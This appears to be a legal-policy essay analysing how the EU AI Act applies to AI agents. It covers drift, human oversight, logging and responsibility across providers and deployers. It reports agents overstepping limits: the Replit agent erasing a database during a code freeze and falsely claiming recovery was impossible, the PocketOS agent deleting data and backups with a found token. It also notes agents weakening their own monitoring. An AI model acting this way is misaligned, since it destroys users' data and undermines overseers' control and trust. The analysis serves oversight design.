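*Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but Schnurr was still waiting for them in June 2026. He suggests that they list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance on medical software does.

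### One recruitment agent over a year

Suppose a software firm assesses a recruitment agent and, in January 2028, sells it to a supermarket chain to rank outside applicants for shop jobs. The documentation lists eight tools, mentions that the agent keeps notes on past decisions, and includes a plan for one retraining a year within stated limits. It doesn't cover replacing the underlying model.

| Month | Change | Is a new assessment due? |
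|---|---|---|
| March | The agent begins to use another tool from the list | No |
| June | It has stored notes on 3,000 past decisions | Only if the notes have affected compliance in a way the firm did not assess |
| September | The firm replaces the underlying model | Yes |
| October | The supermarket connects its staff records and uses the agent for promotions | Yes, and the supermarket is responsible for it |
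| December | The firm retrains the agent on recruiters' feedback | Not if the results stay within the planned limits |

In March, the agent starts to use a different program for extracting text from CVs. Nannini and colleagues class a choice from a documented list of tools as anticipated behaviour, provided that the firm tested it and assessed its risks. But testing the tools one at a time may not be enough. Eight tools can be used in 56 ordered pairs, and a pair can do something that neither tool does alone. For example, the agent could combine its web search with its CV reader to look up applicants' private social media accounts. Both tools would be on the list, but the firm would not have assessed their combined use.

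**June.** The notes are the hardest change to classify. Suppose recruiters turned down several applicants with career breaks for unrelated reasons, and the agent noted that the supermarket prefers people without career breaks. It now ranks applicants with breaks lower. No one released an update, but Article 3(23) doesn't require one. The firm foresaw that the agent would have a memory but not that it would have this effect, which bears directly on the Act's requirements on bias and accuracy. A new assessment is therefore due unless the firm removes the notes and restores the agent to its assessed state.

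The firm could have avoided this by limiting what the agent may store and by testing it with a full memory before sale. The appliedAI Institute for Europe advises developers to use memory only where the task needs it or where a person can regularly check and correct it, because memory can become unstable over time.

The September switch to a new model can change every ranking the agent produces. Schnurr treats this case as open, since it depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update. Here the assessment did not, and the firm can't assume that the old results on accuracy, bias and hidden instructions still hold. It can probably still rely on its earlier tests of the calendar software if the new model sends that software the same commands.

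The firm could reasonably have foreseen the change to a model that did not exist in January by committing to a fixed set of tests and to rejecting any model that failed them. Warning customers that the model "may be updated from time to time" would not be a reasonable way to foresee the change, because it involves no assessment.

The firm may want to try the new model on 5% of applicants before switching. Schnurr notes that this trial could count either as research or as use of a modified system. The Act's exemption for research before sale does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Since the trial version could reject real applicants, the firm would be safer using Article 60, which allows real-world tests of high-risk systems but requires a testing plan, registration and informed consent from the people involved.

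**October.** The supermarket's connector, which is software that lets the agent reach another system, gives the agent performance reviews and attendance data. The firm never tested the agent on this data, and the supermarket uses it to rank employees for promotion. Schnurr considers a very similar example likely to be a substantial modification. He also thinks a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be presumed to be one. There would be no reason for a new assessment if the connector only added a second calendar.

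This change makes the supermarket the provider of the modified agent under Article 25, so it has to carry out the assessment. It may not realize this. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The software firm might therefore retrain the agent in December without knowing that the agent now ranks employees too.

It is less clear whether smaller changes by the supermarket count. If it uses a setting the firm supplied to lower the score needed for the shortlist, the firm presumably foresaw that and should have tested the setting's full range. If it starts using the agent for head-office jobs as well as shop jobs, the use listed in Annex III stays the same, but the firm assessed the agent only for shop jobs. Schnurr asks the Commission to explain how large such an expansion must be before it counts.

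The December retraining changes the model itself, so Nannini and colleagues treat it as a possible substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. A yearly retraining might not count as continuing to learn, but the result should be the same under Article 3(23), which excludes changes the provider planned. If the firm's plan allows a gap of up to three percentage points between the shortlisting rates of men and women, and retraining widens it to seven, the plan doesn't cover the new version, and the firm must discard it or put it through a new conformity assessment.

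Article 3(23) works as written for the tool, the model, the connector and the retraining, because in each case someone can identify the change and compare it with the documentation. The stored notes are different because the firm may not realise that anything has changed.

### Drift that nobody can trace

Drift is a gradual change in behaviour that nobody released as an update, such as the effect of the notes on career breaks. Nannini and colleagues claim that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot meet the Act. This is because a provider that can't tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in the assessment can't show that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

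They propose treating the agent's running state as a version of the product. The provider saves a snapshot of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, and continuously compares its behaviour with the results of the original assessment. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the provider reviews whether this counts as a substantial modification. In June the software firm could give the agent the same test CVs twice, once with January's memory and once with June's. If the agent ranked applicants with career breaks lower only when using June's memory, the firm would know which memory to delete.

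In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues called their conclusion the current legal position. They knew of the Commission's proposals for the Digital Omnibus but wrote before it was adopted. The Omnibus then postponed the high-risk duties, so their conclusion is a forecast for December 2027. Until then, these requirements do not stop anyone from selling such an agent.

Ordinary variation within an assessed range is not a modification. A language model may rank the same forty CVs slightly differently on two runs without becoming a new product. Nannini and colleagues accept this, and Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw. But a provider can rely on this only if it has defined the range and can tell when the agent has left it.

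Detecting drift can take a lot of testing. Suppose the firm uses borderline CVs, each with a 30% chance of being shortlisted on any run. If it tests 200 of them, the measured rate will usually fall between 24% and 36% by chance alone, so the firm will probably not notice if the agent's true rate drops to 26%. With 5,000 CVs, the measured rate will usually fall between 29% and 31%, and the same drop stands out. So whether drift is traceable depends partly on how much a provider is willing to spend looking for it.

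The range of planned changes also has to be fair. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define their initial assessment, and a provider that checks its own work has an incentive to make it cover nearly every possible change. The best safeguard is that planned changes must still meet the high-risk requirements. A provider whose range allows a ten-point gap between men and women should have to show that the agent would be acceptable with a gap that large.

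Small changes can also add up. If a firm allows each version to differ by two points from the one before, six updates can move the agent twelve points from the version it assessed. Nannini and colleagues propose comparing every version with the original, which prevents this. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but he warns that this would mean extra work for companies. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would have to do some of that work.

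A firm can save its agent's memory in a snapshot, but not a model that runs on another company's servers, so it can't repeat January's test once that company withdraws the model. Old snapshots also contain applicants' personal data, which the firm isn't allowed to keep indefinitely. Nannini and colleagues concede that nobody has yet published adequate methods for showing that the behaviour of a group of agents has stayed within bounds. They cite a study by Rath that measured drift in such groups but found that it develops unevenly and that existing monitoring was not designed to detect it.

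Their claim is persuasive in a narrower form. When nobody can trace an agent's drift, the provider fails because it cannot tell whether the agent is still within its range, although Article 9 and the duty to monitor a system after sale require it to find out. The drift is not automatically a substantial modification, since the agent may still be well within that range. For gradual drift, Article 3(23) works only if the Commission's guidelines add a fixed baseline and a minimum frequency of comparison.

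Even this might not cover agents sold before the high-risk duties begin, because they are exempt until their design changes significantly. Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so an unplanned model replacement would probably end the exemption. But if an agent's memory slowly changes its rankings, the provider can argue that the design hasn't changed.

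## Human oversight of actions that cannot be undone

A recruitment agent that ranked test CVs fairly in a conformity assessment can still reject the wrong applicant when it is in use. The AI Act relies on people to stop such errors. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it during use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee it. Both duties start in December 2027 for recruitment agents.

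### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Under paragraph 4, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
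- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or press a stop button (or something similar) that halts the system "in a safe state"

The provider can build these measures into the system, describe measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used, so an agent that acts alone needs more of them than a program that drafts letters.

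These powers work better for a ranking than for a rejection email. If the agent marks an applicant down for a career break, an employee can move her back up before the ranking affects her. Once the agent has emailed her a rejection, the employer can apologise, but it can't give her a job that somebody else has already accepted.

Article 14(4)(d) also refers to reversing an "output". If the output is only the command that the agent sends to the email service, reversing it achieves nothing once the email has been sent. The power to reverse an output helps with agents only if "output" includes the effect and somebody has a practical way to undo it.

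Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer that uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Article 14 contains no such rule for payments, emails or deletions.

### What the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions, and must monitor the system based on those instructions. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

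The provider has to design for oversight and specify the measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the deployer doesn't have to put those measures into practice. They say the deployer's duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and its duty to monitor requires only passive observation and, if necessary, suspension. On this reading, an employer could lawfully leave an approval screen for rejections switched off, even if the provider had built it and recommended it in the manual.

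The text supports a stronger duty than that. If the instructions say that a recruiter must approve every rejection, an employer that lets the agent send rejections without that approval is not following them and so breaches Article 26(1). Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The employer can therefore choose who approves the rejections and when, but this freedom presupposes that someone approves them.

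However, the reply depends on good instructions, and a provider that sells its agent as a way to save labour has little reason to write demanding ones. An instruction such as "ensure appropriate human oversight" would give an authority almost nothing to enforce. Gardhouse and colleagues add that providers may not know enough to write better instructions, because the Act doesn't make model companies disclose enough about how their models behave. Deployers may also do less than the text requires. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies that have to show who oversees a system tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Article 26 therefore works for agents only if the instructions, or a standard behind them, specify which actions need a person's approval.

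### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

Article 14 would not have covered either of the next two cases even if it had been in force, because coding agents usually fall outside the high-risk class. The cases are still good tests of its oversight powers, because in both an agent deleted a company's live database.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days of work he told the agent to freeze the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. The San Francisco news site SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. When he returned to the project, the agent had erased the database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

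Lemkin was apparently away when the agent ran the command, so a stop button would not have helped. Replit could have intervened much earlier by blocking changes to the live database during a freeze. As far as the reports show, the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore because it still had permission to change the database.

The power to reverse mattered more. The agent claimed that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also undoes database changes, although the passage refers to the "development environment" and this database was live. Replit eventually recovered the data. An overseer who has to ask the agent what can be undone is in a poor position to oversee it. The provider should supply that information independently of the agent, and Article 14(4)(a) is broad enough to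 require this.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had access to the company's live systems at the cloud provider Railway while it worked on a routine task, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

The agent tried to fix a mismatch in login credentials by deleting a storage volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the volume held both the live data and the recent backups, and that the agent used an access token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed such deletions. The agent needed only one call to Railway, and the whole episode took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and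 Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The Verge warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account, and adds that the data was eventually recovered.

| Moment | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Replit could have blocked changes to the live database | PocketOS could have restricted the token; Railway could have kept the backups elsewhere |
| When the agent proposed the deletion | Lemkin could have refused it, if the software had held the command for his approval | An engineer could have refused it, if Cursor or Railway had held the command |
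| During the deletion | Lemkin was away | Nobody had a realistic chance to react |
| Afterwards | Replit recovered the data | The data came back, but customers had already lost service |

An approval request alone might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. An engineer asked to approve deleting a volume identified only by a long ID might have assumed it held test data and clicked yes. To interpret the request correctly, which is the aim of Article 14(4)(c), the engineer would have needed to be told that the volume held the live database and its backups.

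### When a stop button helps

A stop button works only if someone is watching, recognises the problem, and still has time to act. At PocketOS, pressing it after Railway had received the deletion call would have stopped the agent but not the deletion itself.

Human oversight can do more when harm builds up over many steps. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted a developer's files in bulk. If it deleted them at an even rate, a person who stopped it after 30 seconds would have saved roughly 34,000 of the 48,000 files.

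Gardhouse and colleagues add that a switch that stops an agent automatically needs a trigger specified in advance, which is hard for an agent that meets new situations. They also point out that after an irreversible action, there may be no safe state to return to. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes such a loss, in which an agent reportedly had access to the production server and wiped a finished season, destroying months of work.

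Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, five could not easily be interrupted before they finished, and only five offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. A high-risk agent that nobody can interrupt would breach Article 14(4)(e). That provision works as written for long tasks made up of many small steps, but it fails for a deletion that takes one command, because the database would be gone before anyone could press even a working stop button.

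### How people approve actions in practice

If an action cannot be stopped in time, a person has to approve it beforehand. The largest body of evidence on whether people review actions carefully before approving them comes from Anthropic, which can see how customers use Claude Code.

New users let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong, and that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". That makes sense for code, which a developer can restore to an earlier version,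 but nobody at PocketOS was in a position to intervene when it mattered.

Data from outside Anthropic shows a similar pattern of interruptions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. They objected to what the agent had done after about 46% of prompts, so most of their corrections came after the agent had responded.

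Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. But 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. They may have stronger opinions about plans, but they do seem to read them.

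Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent. Once in each session, researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Even with generous allowances for these problems, 13.6% is very low for what many companies treat as their main safeguard.

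*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, provides similar evidence. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss the damage from such actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. The sample was not meant to represent all developers, and the answers were self-reported.

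Their results also cast doubt on Article 14(4)(b), which requires only that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowledge probably doesn't cause carelessness, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but it doesn't appear to prevent it either. In earlier experiments that Wu and colleagues cite, people paid less attention to a warning each time they saw it, and watched automation less closely when they were busy with something else.

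### Two hundred actions an hour

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each. The reviewer would reach the fiftieth request after 15 minutes and would spend 33 minutes of every hour reviewing. A second agent working at the same speed would raise that to 67 minutes. Ten seconds is enough to read a command, but hardly enough to find out whether a storage volume contains the only backups.

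Most of those requests don't need human review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible. At that rate, about two in 200 requests would be irreversible, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would use ten minutes of the hour.

The estimate is rough because Claude classified each action in isolation and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering. A recruitment agent that sends 200 rejections an hour takes 200 actions an hour that nobody can undo. Any such filter also has to recognise the dangerous actions, and the PocketOS deletion could easily have looked like routine clean-up.

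Companies can avoid part of the problem by making more actions reversible. The employer could hold all rejections until the evening, so that a recruiter can check the whole shortlist before any email is sent. A cloud provider could keep deleted volumes for a few days. These measures add some delay and use some storage, but they let the overseer reverse an action.

An automated check can also take over some of the reviewing. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that Anthropic's check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Article 14 requires oversight by people, so the provider of a high-risk agent could use such a check to decide what a person reviews, but not to replace that person.

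### Checking afterwards, during or beforehand

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how scientists in a computational biology laboratory supervise agents. They distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering the agent beforehand by setting its task, limits and permissions. Approving individual actions is a narrower form of advance control.

| Method | Where it suits | Where it fails |
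|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards | Rankings, drafts, code with saved versions, small refunds | Deletions with no separate backup, messages to strangers |
| Live monitoring | Long tasks in which damage builds up gradually | Single commands that take effect at once |
| Approval beforehand | Rare actions with no dependable way back | Frequent routine actions, because attention fades |

Review afterwards is the cheapest of these and is usually good enough for actions that can be undone. If the refund agent wrongly pays out €40, the shop can find the mistake that evening and absorb the loss or ask for the money back. The review still has to come soon enough, because a ranking of candidates that is easy to correct on the day the agent produces it is nearly impossible to correct once the successful candidate has started work.

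Live monitoring is the most demanding form of oversight for people, and it may become harder as agents improve. Passi and Singh observe that when an agent is right most of the time, its supervisors grow complacent and failures become harder to spot. Some agents have also weakened their own monitoring, so the overseer cannot assume the display is complete.

Of the three, only approval beforehand can prevent the loss from an irreversible action. The software has to hold the specific command for approval when the agent issues it. Approving a plan is not enough, even though people seem to read plans more carefully. A plan for the routine task at PocketOS would probably not have mentioned deletion, because the agent turned to it only after running into the credential problem.

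*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar rule from a practitioner: irreversible or far-reaching actions always need human approval, while other types of action can go ahead without it once people have approved about 95% of them unchanged. The first half of the rule is sound, but no measurements support the 95% threshold, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it is a poor test. A high approval rate can mean that the agent is reliable or that people aren't reading the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests, and the testers approved most of the dangerous ones too.

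Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's risks and level of autonomy, so a regulator could require a high-risk agent to get a person's approval before taking any irreversible action. The deployer, which keeps the backups, would have to help list those actions. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 would have to address the lack of oversight when a system carries out many steps alone. The draft standard on human oversight is the natural place for the approval rule. Without that rule, Article 14 works for rankings and other outputs that people can correct, but needs supplementing for actions they can't undo.

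### Who takes the blame

A person who approves 200 actions an hour will sooner or later approve a bad one. HumanXAI (2026) summarises an analysis of Article 14 by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who finds that automation bias and the limits of human attention seriously weaken oversight. Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

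The argument over PocketOS shows how readily people look for a single culprit. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed both Cursor, which was running Claude, and Railway's infrastructure, but Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that the online reaction went against him. Both sides have a point. PocketOS let an agent work on live systems with a token whose permissions the company hadn't checked, and Railway's system deleted the backups along with the data.

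Crane ran the company and could have changed how it used the agent, but an employee assigned to watch a recruitment agent usually can't. The Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer, not on that employee, but an employer can still discipline whoever clicked "approve". Article 26(2) offers some protection if authorities enforce it as written, because an employee who has ten seconds to review each rejection and no power to slow the agent down lacks both the "authority" and the "necessary support" that the employer must provide.

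## Activity records and the division of responsibility

An employee blamed for approving a bad action needs a record of what the agent proposed and how much time the employee had to read the proposal. A court needs the same record to decide which company was at fault. The AI Act requires records for high-risk systems and divides responsibility for those systems among the companies that supply and use them.

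Suppose the shop that sells the kettles buys a purchasing agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's language model. An employee tells the agent to order 40 kettles at €25 each. A wholesaler's AI agent handles the sale, confirms the price per kettle, and takes "40" to mean 40 cartons of ten. The shop's agent accepts and pays €10,000 instead of €1,000 through a payment service, and 400 kettles arrive.

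### The duty to keep records

The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, or the deployer's monitoring during use.

Two other articles require companies to keep the system's logs. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, and Article 26(6) applies to deployers in nearly the same words. Both must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

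Article 13 requires instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists their contents, including the intended purpose, tested accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and planned changes. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. The list doesn't mention tools or permissions, although a provider could treat a dangerous permission as a known risk. Article 13 works as written for the agent the provider sold, but once the deployer connects a new tool, the instructions no longer describe the agent in use. The article therefore needs a rule on who updates them.

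The Omnibus postponed these duties but did not reword them. The Commission may limit some of them for AI in regulated products if sector law already gives equal protection, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### What a useful record contains

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other systems must determine for themselves which events are relevant.

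Two draft standards are meant to help. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) is the European version of an international draft on AI logging. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) makes that draft part of its own requirements and links them to the Act. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.

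The shop would need answers to five questions to find out why 400 kettles arrived. The right-hand column is based on the 2025 draft and on a summary of its later clauses in *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German engineering association.

| Question | Entry for the kettle purchase | Draft logging standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | A named employee, at 09:02: "order 40 kettles" | A user's request triggers an entry, with the user's ID where privacy permits |
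| Which permission did the agent use? | A payment token limited to €12,000 a month | Not among the listed contents |
| Which tool did it call, with what content? | The wholesaler's order interface: product number, quantity 40 | Component identifier and data content |
| What changed? | 40 cartons ordered, €10,000 paid | The outcome of a request triggers an entry |
| Who approved it? | Nobody, because the sum was under the limit | Human interventions trigger an entry |

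Somebody can find the mistake only by comparing the quantity the agent sent with the quantity the wholesaler booked. The agent's summary would probably read "ordered 40 kettles". The log entry on what changed should therefore come from the wholesaler's confirmation or the payment service, not from the agent. The draft allows this, since it includes outside observers and other AI systems among the sources of a log.

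But it leaves the provider a lot of discretion. The provider chooses which events the system records based on risk, and the system has to link related entries only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the purpose and technically feasible. A provider that recorded little beyond software errors would have almost no record of the kettles, because no software failed. It would still have to justify its choice of events in the technical documentation.

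CEN-CENELEC also concedes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is especially true of agents that gain new tools. The newer European draft has one clause on continually reassessing which events to log and another on events that may indicate a substantial modification.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of every tool call is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the last row of the table, for example, the missing approval leaves no event to record, so an investigator could not tell whether the shop had chosen to let the limit replace approval or had forgotten to set up an approval step. IAPP recommends that deployers document who the reviewer is, what authority they have, and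 what should prompt them to intervene. An investigator could then compare the log with what was supposed to happen.

### Does logging carry over best?

Record-keeping is arguably the high-risk duty that suits agents best. Article 12 applies to events, so it covers a sent email or a deleted file without a broad reading of the word "output". The duty also doesn't depend on a task having a right answer, on the product staying the same, or on a person reacting in time.

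Agents are also easy to log, because the software that carries out each function call can save a copy first. Article 12 works as written for the recruitment agent, since its provider can hardly deny that a rejection email is relevant to monitoring the agent. The standards should still list permissions and approvals among the things to log, because the Act does not require anyone to record them outside biometric identification.

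Privacy limits how much a company should record. A complete log of the recruitment agent's activity would contain every CV it read and perhaps an applicant's remark about an illness. The employer might delete a CV and still have a copy in the log. It could instead log a hash, a short code that is computed from a document and changes if the document does. The hash can later confirm which version of a CV the agent read, but only if somebody has kept the CV.

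Logs also record what staff do. A record showing that a reviewer had ten seconds for each rejection could protect that reviewer from unfair blame, but it would also let the employer rank reviewers by speed. According to VDE, the draft calls for rules on who may read, write and delete logs, but such rules don't stop an employer from misusing a log it is allowed to read.

Keeping activity records for six months may be too short. Under the Product Liability Directive, people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. By then the provider and the deployer may both have lawfully deleted the evidence. Keeping everything for longer would make the privacy problem worse, so it would be better to keep a small record of irreversible actions for years and the full text for months.

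The words "under their control" create a different gap. The shop can keep its agent's messages, but the wholesaler holds the booking and the payment service holds the transfer. Articles 19 and 26(6) don't require anyone to make these records match. A shared order number would help, as would an agent identifier that all three companies store.

These duties bind only high-risk systems, which is their biggest limit. Nannini and colleagues place agents that check invoices and trigger payments outside that class unless they assess creditworthiness, so the AI Act doesn't require anyone to log the kettle purchase. Most firms will keep some logs anyway to fix faults and do their accounts, but they can choose what to record, and a firm that expects a dispute may prefer to record less.

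### Five companies and one purchase

Each company in the kettle purchase has duties under the Act only if it fits one of the Act's roles.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties here |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Inform the software firm about the model; manage systemic risk if the model is in the top tier |
| Software firm | Provider of an AI system | Design the agent to identify itself to people |
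| Shop | Deployer | Support its staff's AI literacy |
| Payment service | None for supplying this tool | None under the Act |
| Wholesaler | Deployer of its own sales agent | Support its staff's AI literacy |

Article 53(1)(b) requires the model company to give the software firm enough information to meet the firm's own obligations. Hacker and Holweg explain that the two companies' duties are cumulative, so the software firm cannot meet its own by pointing to the model company's. This division makes sense because the model company knows the model best and the software firm knows the tools, though neither knows how this wholesaler counts kettles.

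As a toolmaker, the payment service has none of the six roles that the Austrian regulator RTR lists: provider, product manufacturer, authorised representative, importer, distributor and deployer. If it ran its own AI to detect fraud, it would be the deployer of that system, but this would not make it responsible for the shop's agent. Financial law and the payment service's contract with the shop apply instead.

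The Act covers the wholesaler, but only for its own agent. No duty covers the exchange between the two agents, which is where the mistake happened. The disclosure rule doesn't apply, since no person took part.

If the shop's agent were put to a high-risk use, the rules would cover the payment service indirectly, as a supplier. The European Commission's *Article 25* text requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus extended this rule to suppliers of AI models. The wholesaler still wouldn't be covered, because it sells kettles to the shop and supplies nothing that goes into the shop's agent.

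### When the customer becomes the provider

If the shop asked its agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing people's creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way becomes its provider. The shop would then have to carry out a conformity assessment and meet the other high-risk requirements.

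A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. If it only adds its name, a contract can allocate the duties differently. Article 25 has no such exception for a company that modifies the system or changes its purpose, so the shop could not make the software firm the legal provider by contract.

The software firm stops being the provider of the shop's copy, but remains the provider of the agents it has sold to others. It must cooperate with the shop. Since the Omnibus, Article 25(2) spells out that this includes, where relevant:

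- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

In this case, the software firm might tell the shop that the agent sometimes confuses quantities, and give it a test account for trying out invented loan applications. The duty doesn't override trade secrets, and the firm can pass on only the information it has. To learn more about the model, the shop would need its own agreement with the model company, which has little reason to negotiate with one shop. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, but the Act provides for these only in contracts with suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, and that provision doesn't mention AI models.

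The software firm doesn't have to provide any of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a firm whose customer ignores a plain warning, but it also gives every software firm a reason to put the warning in its standard terms. The shop would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. It could lawfully only drop the idea or buy another product.

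With the exclusion, the improved duty to help a customer who changes a system's purpose will rarely apply to general-purpose agents. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, such an agent is high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. If the provider does exclude them, it will usually have done so clearly enough that it owes no help. If it doesn't, the agent is already high-risk, so a customer who uses it for credit hasn't changed its class. The duty matters more for specialised products, such as this purchasing agent, if the provider never mentioned high-risk uses.

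The exemption is also loosely drafted, because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role. Read literally, it means that a firm that excluded high-risk use would remain a provider of the shop's credit system alongside the shop. Legislators probably did not intend this, since the exemption's closing words refer only to cooperation and documents.

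Article 25(1) works as written, because it makes the company that chose the risky use responsible for it. Article 25(2) needs a supplement. A clear exclusion could reasonably spare the software firm from providing test access, but telling a customer about known failure modes takes little effort and might prevent unfair refusals of credit. The Commission could specify how clear an exclusion has to be. Guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain were in preparation when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, according to a document published by the Council of the EU.

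### The same purchase under Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before use, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and help users use it responsibly.

It covers the kettle purchase because it isn't limited to systems classed as high-risk. The shop would first decide which wholesalers the agent may deal with and how much it may spend, and then decide when a person must approve an action. If it required approval for orders above €2,000, an employee would have seen the €10,000 order before the agent paid. The shop would also be expected to divide responsibilities among its own staff and with outside suppliers, including the payment service.

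The framework therefore starts with permissions and approvals, the two parts of the record that European law largely leaves open. Its weakness is that a shop can ignore it without penalty. Even a shop that follows it can't control the wholesaler's agent, and who pays for the extra kettles still depends on ordinary law. A European shop could adopt the same measures, which would probably have done more to prevent this mistake than anything the AI Act requires of the five companies.

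### Whether contracts and liability law fill the gaps

Hacker and Holweg would hold the shop to the contract its agent made, so the wholesaler knows who is responsible. The shop could then try to recover its loss from the software firm, and the software firm from the model company. Businesses can also agree beforehand who bears which loss, buy insurance, or pay more for an agent with a guarantee. They know their own transactions better than a legislator does. The law of mistake might also help the shop, particularly if it can show that the wholesaler caused the misunderstanding. The messages between the two agents would be the main evidence.

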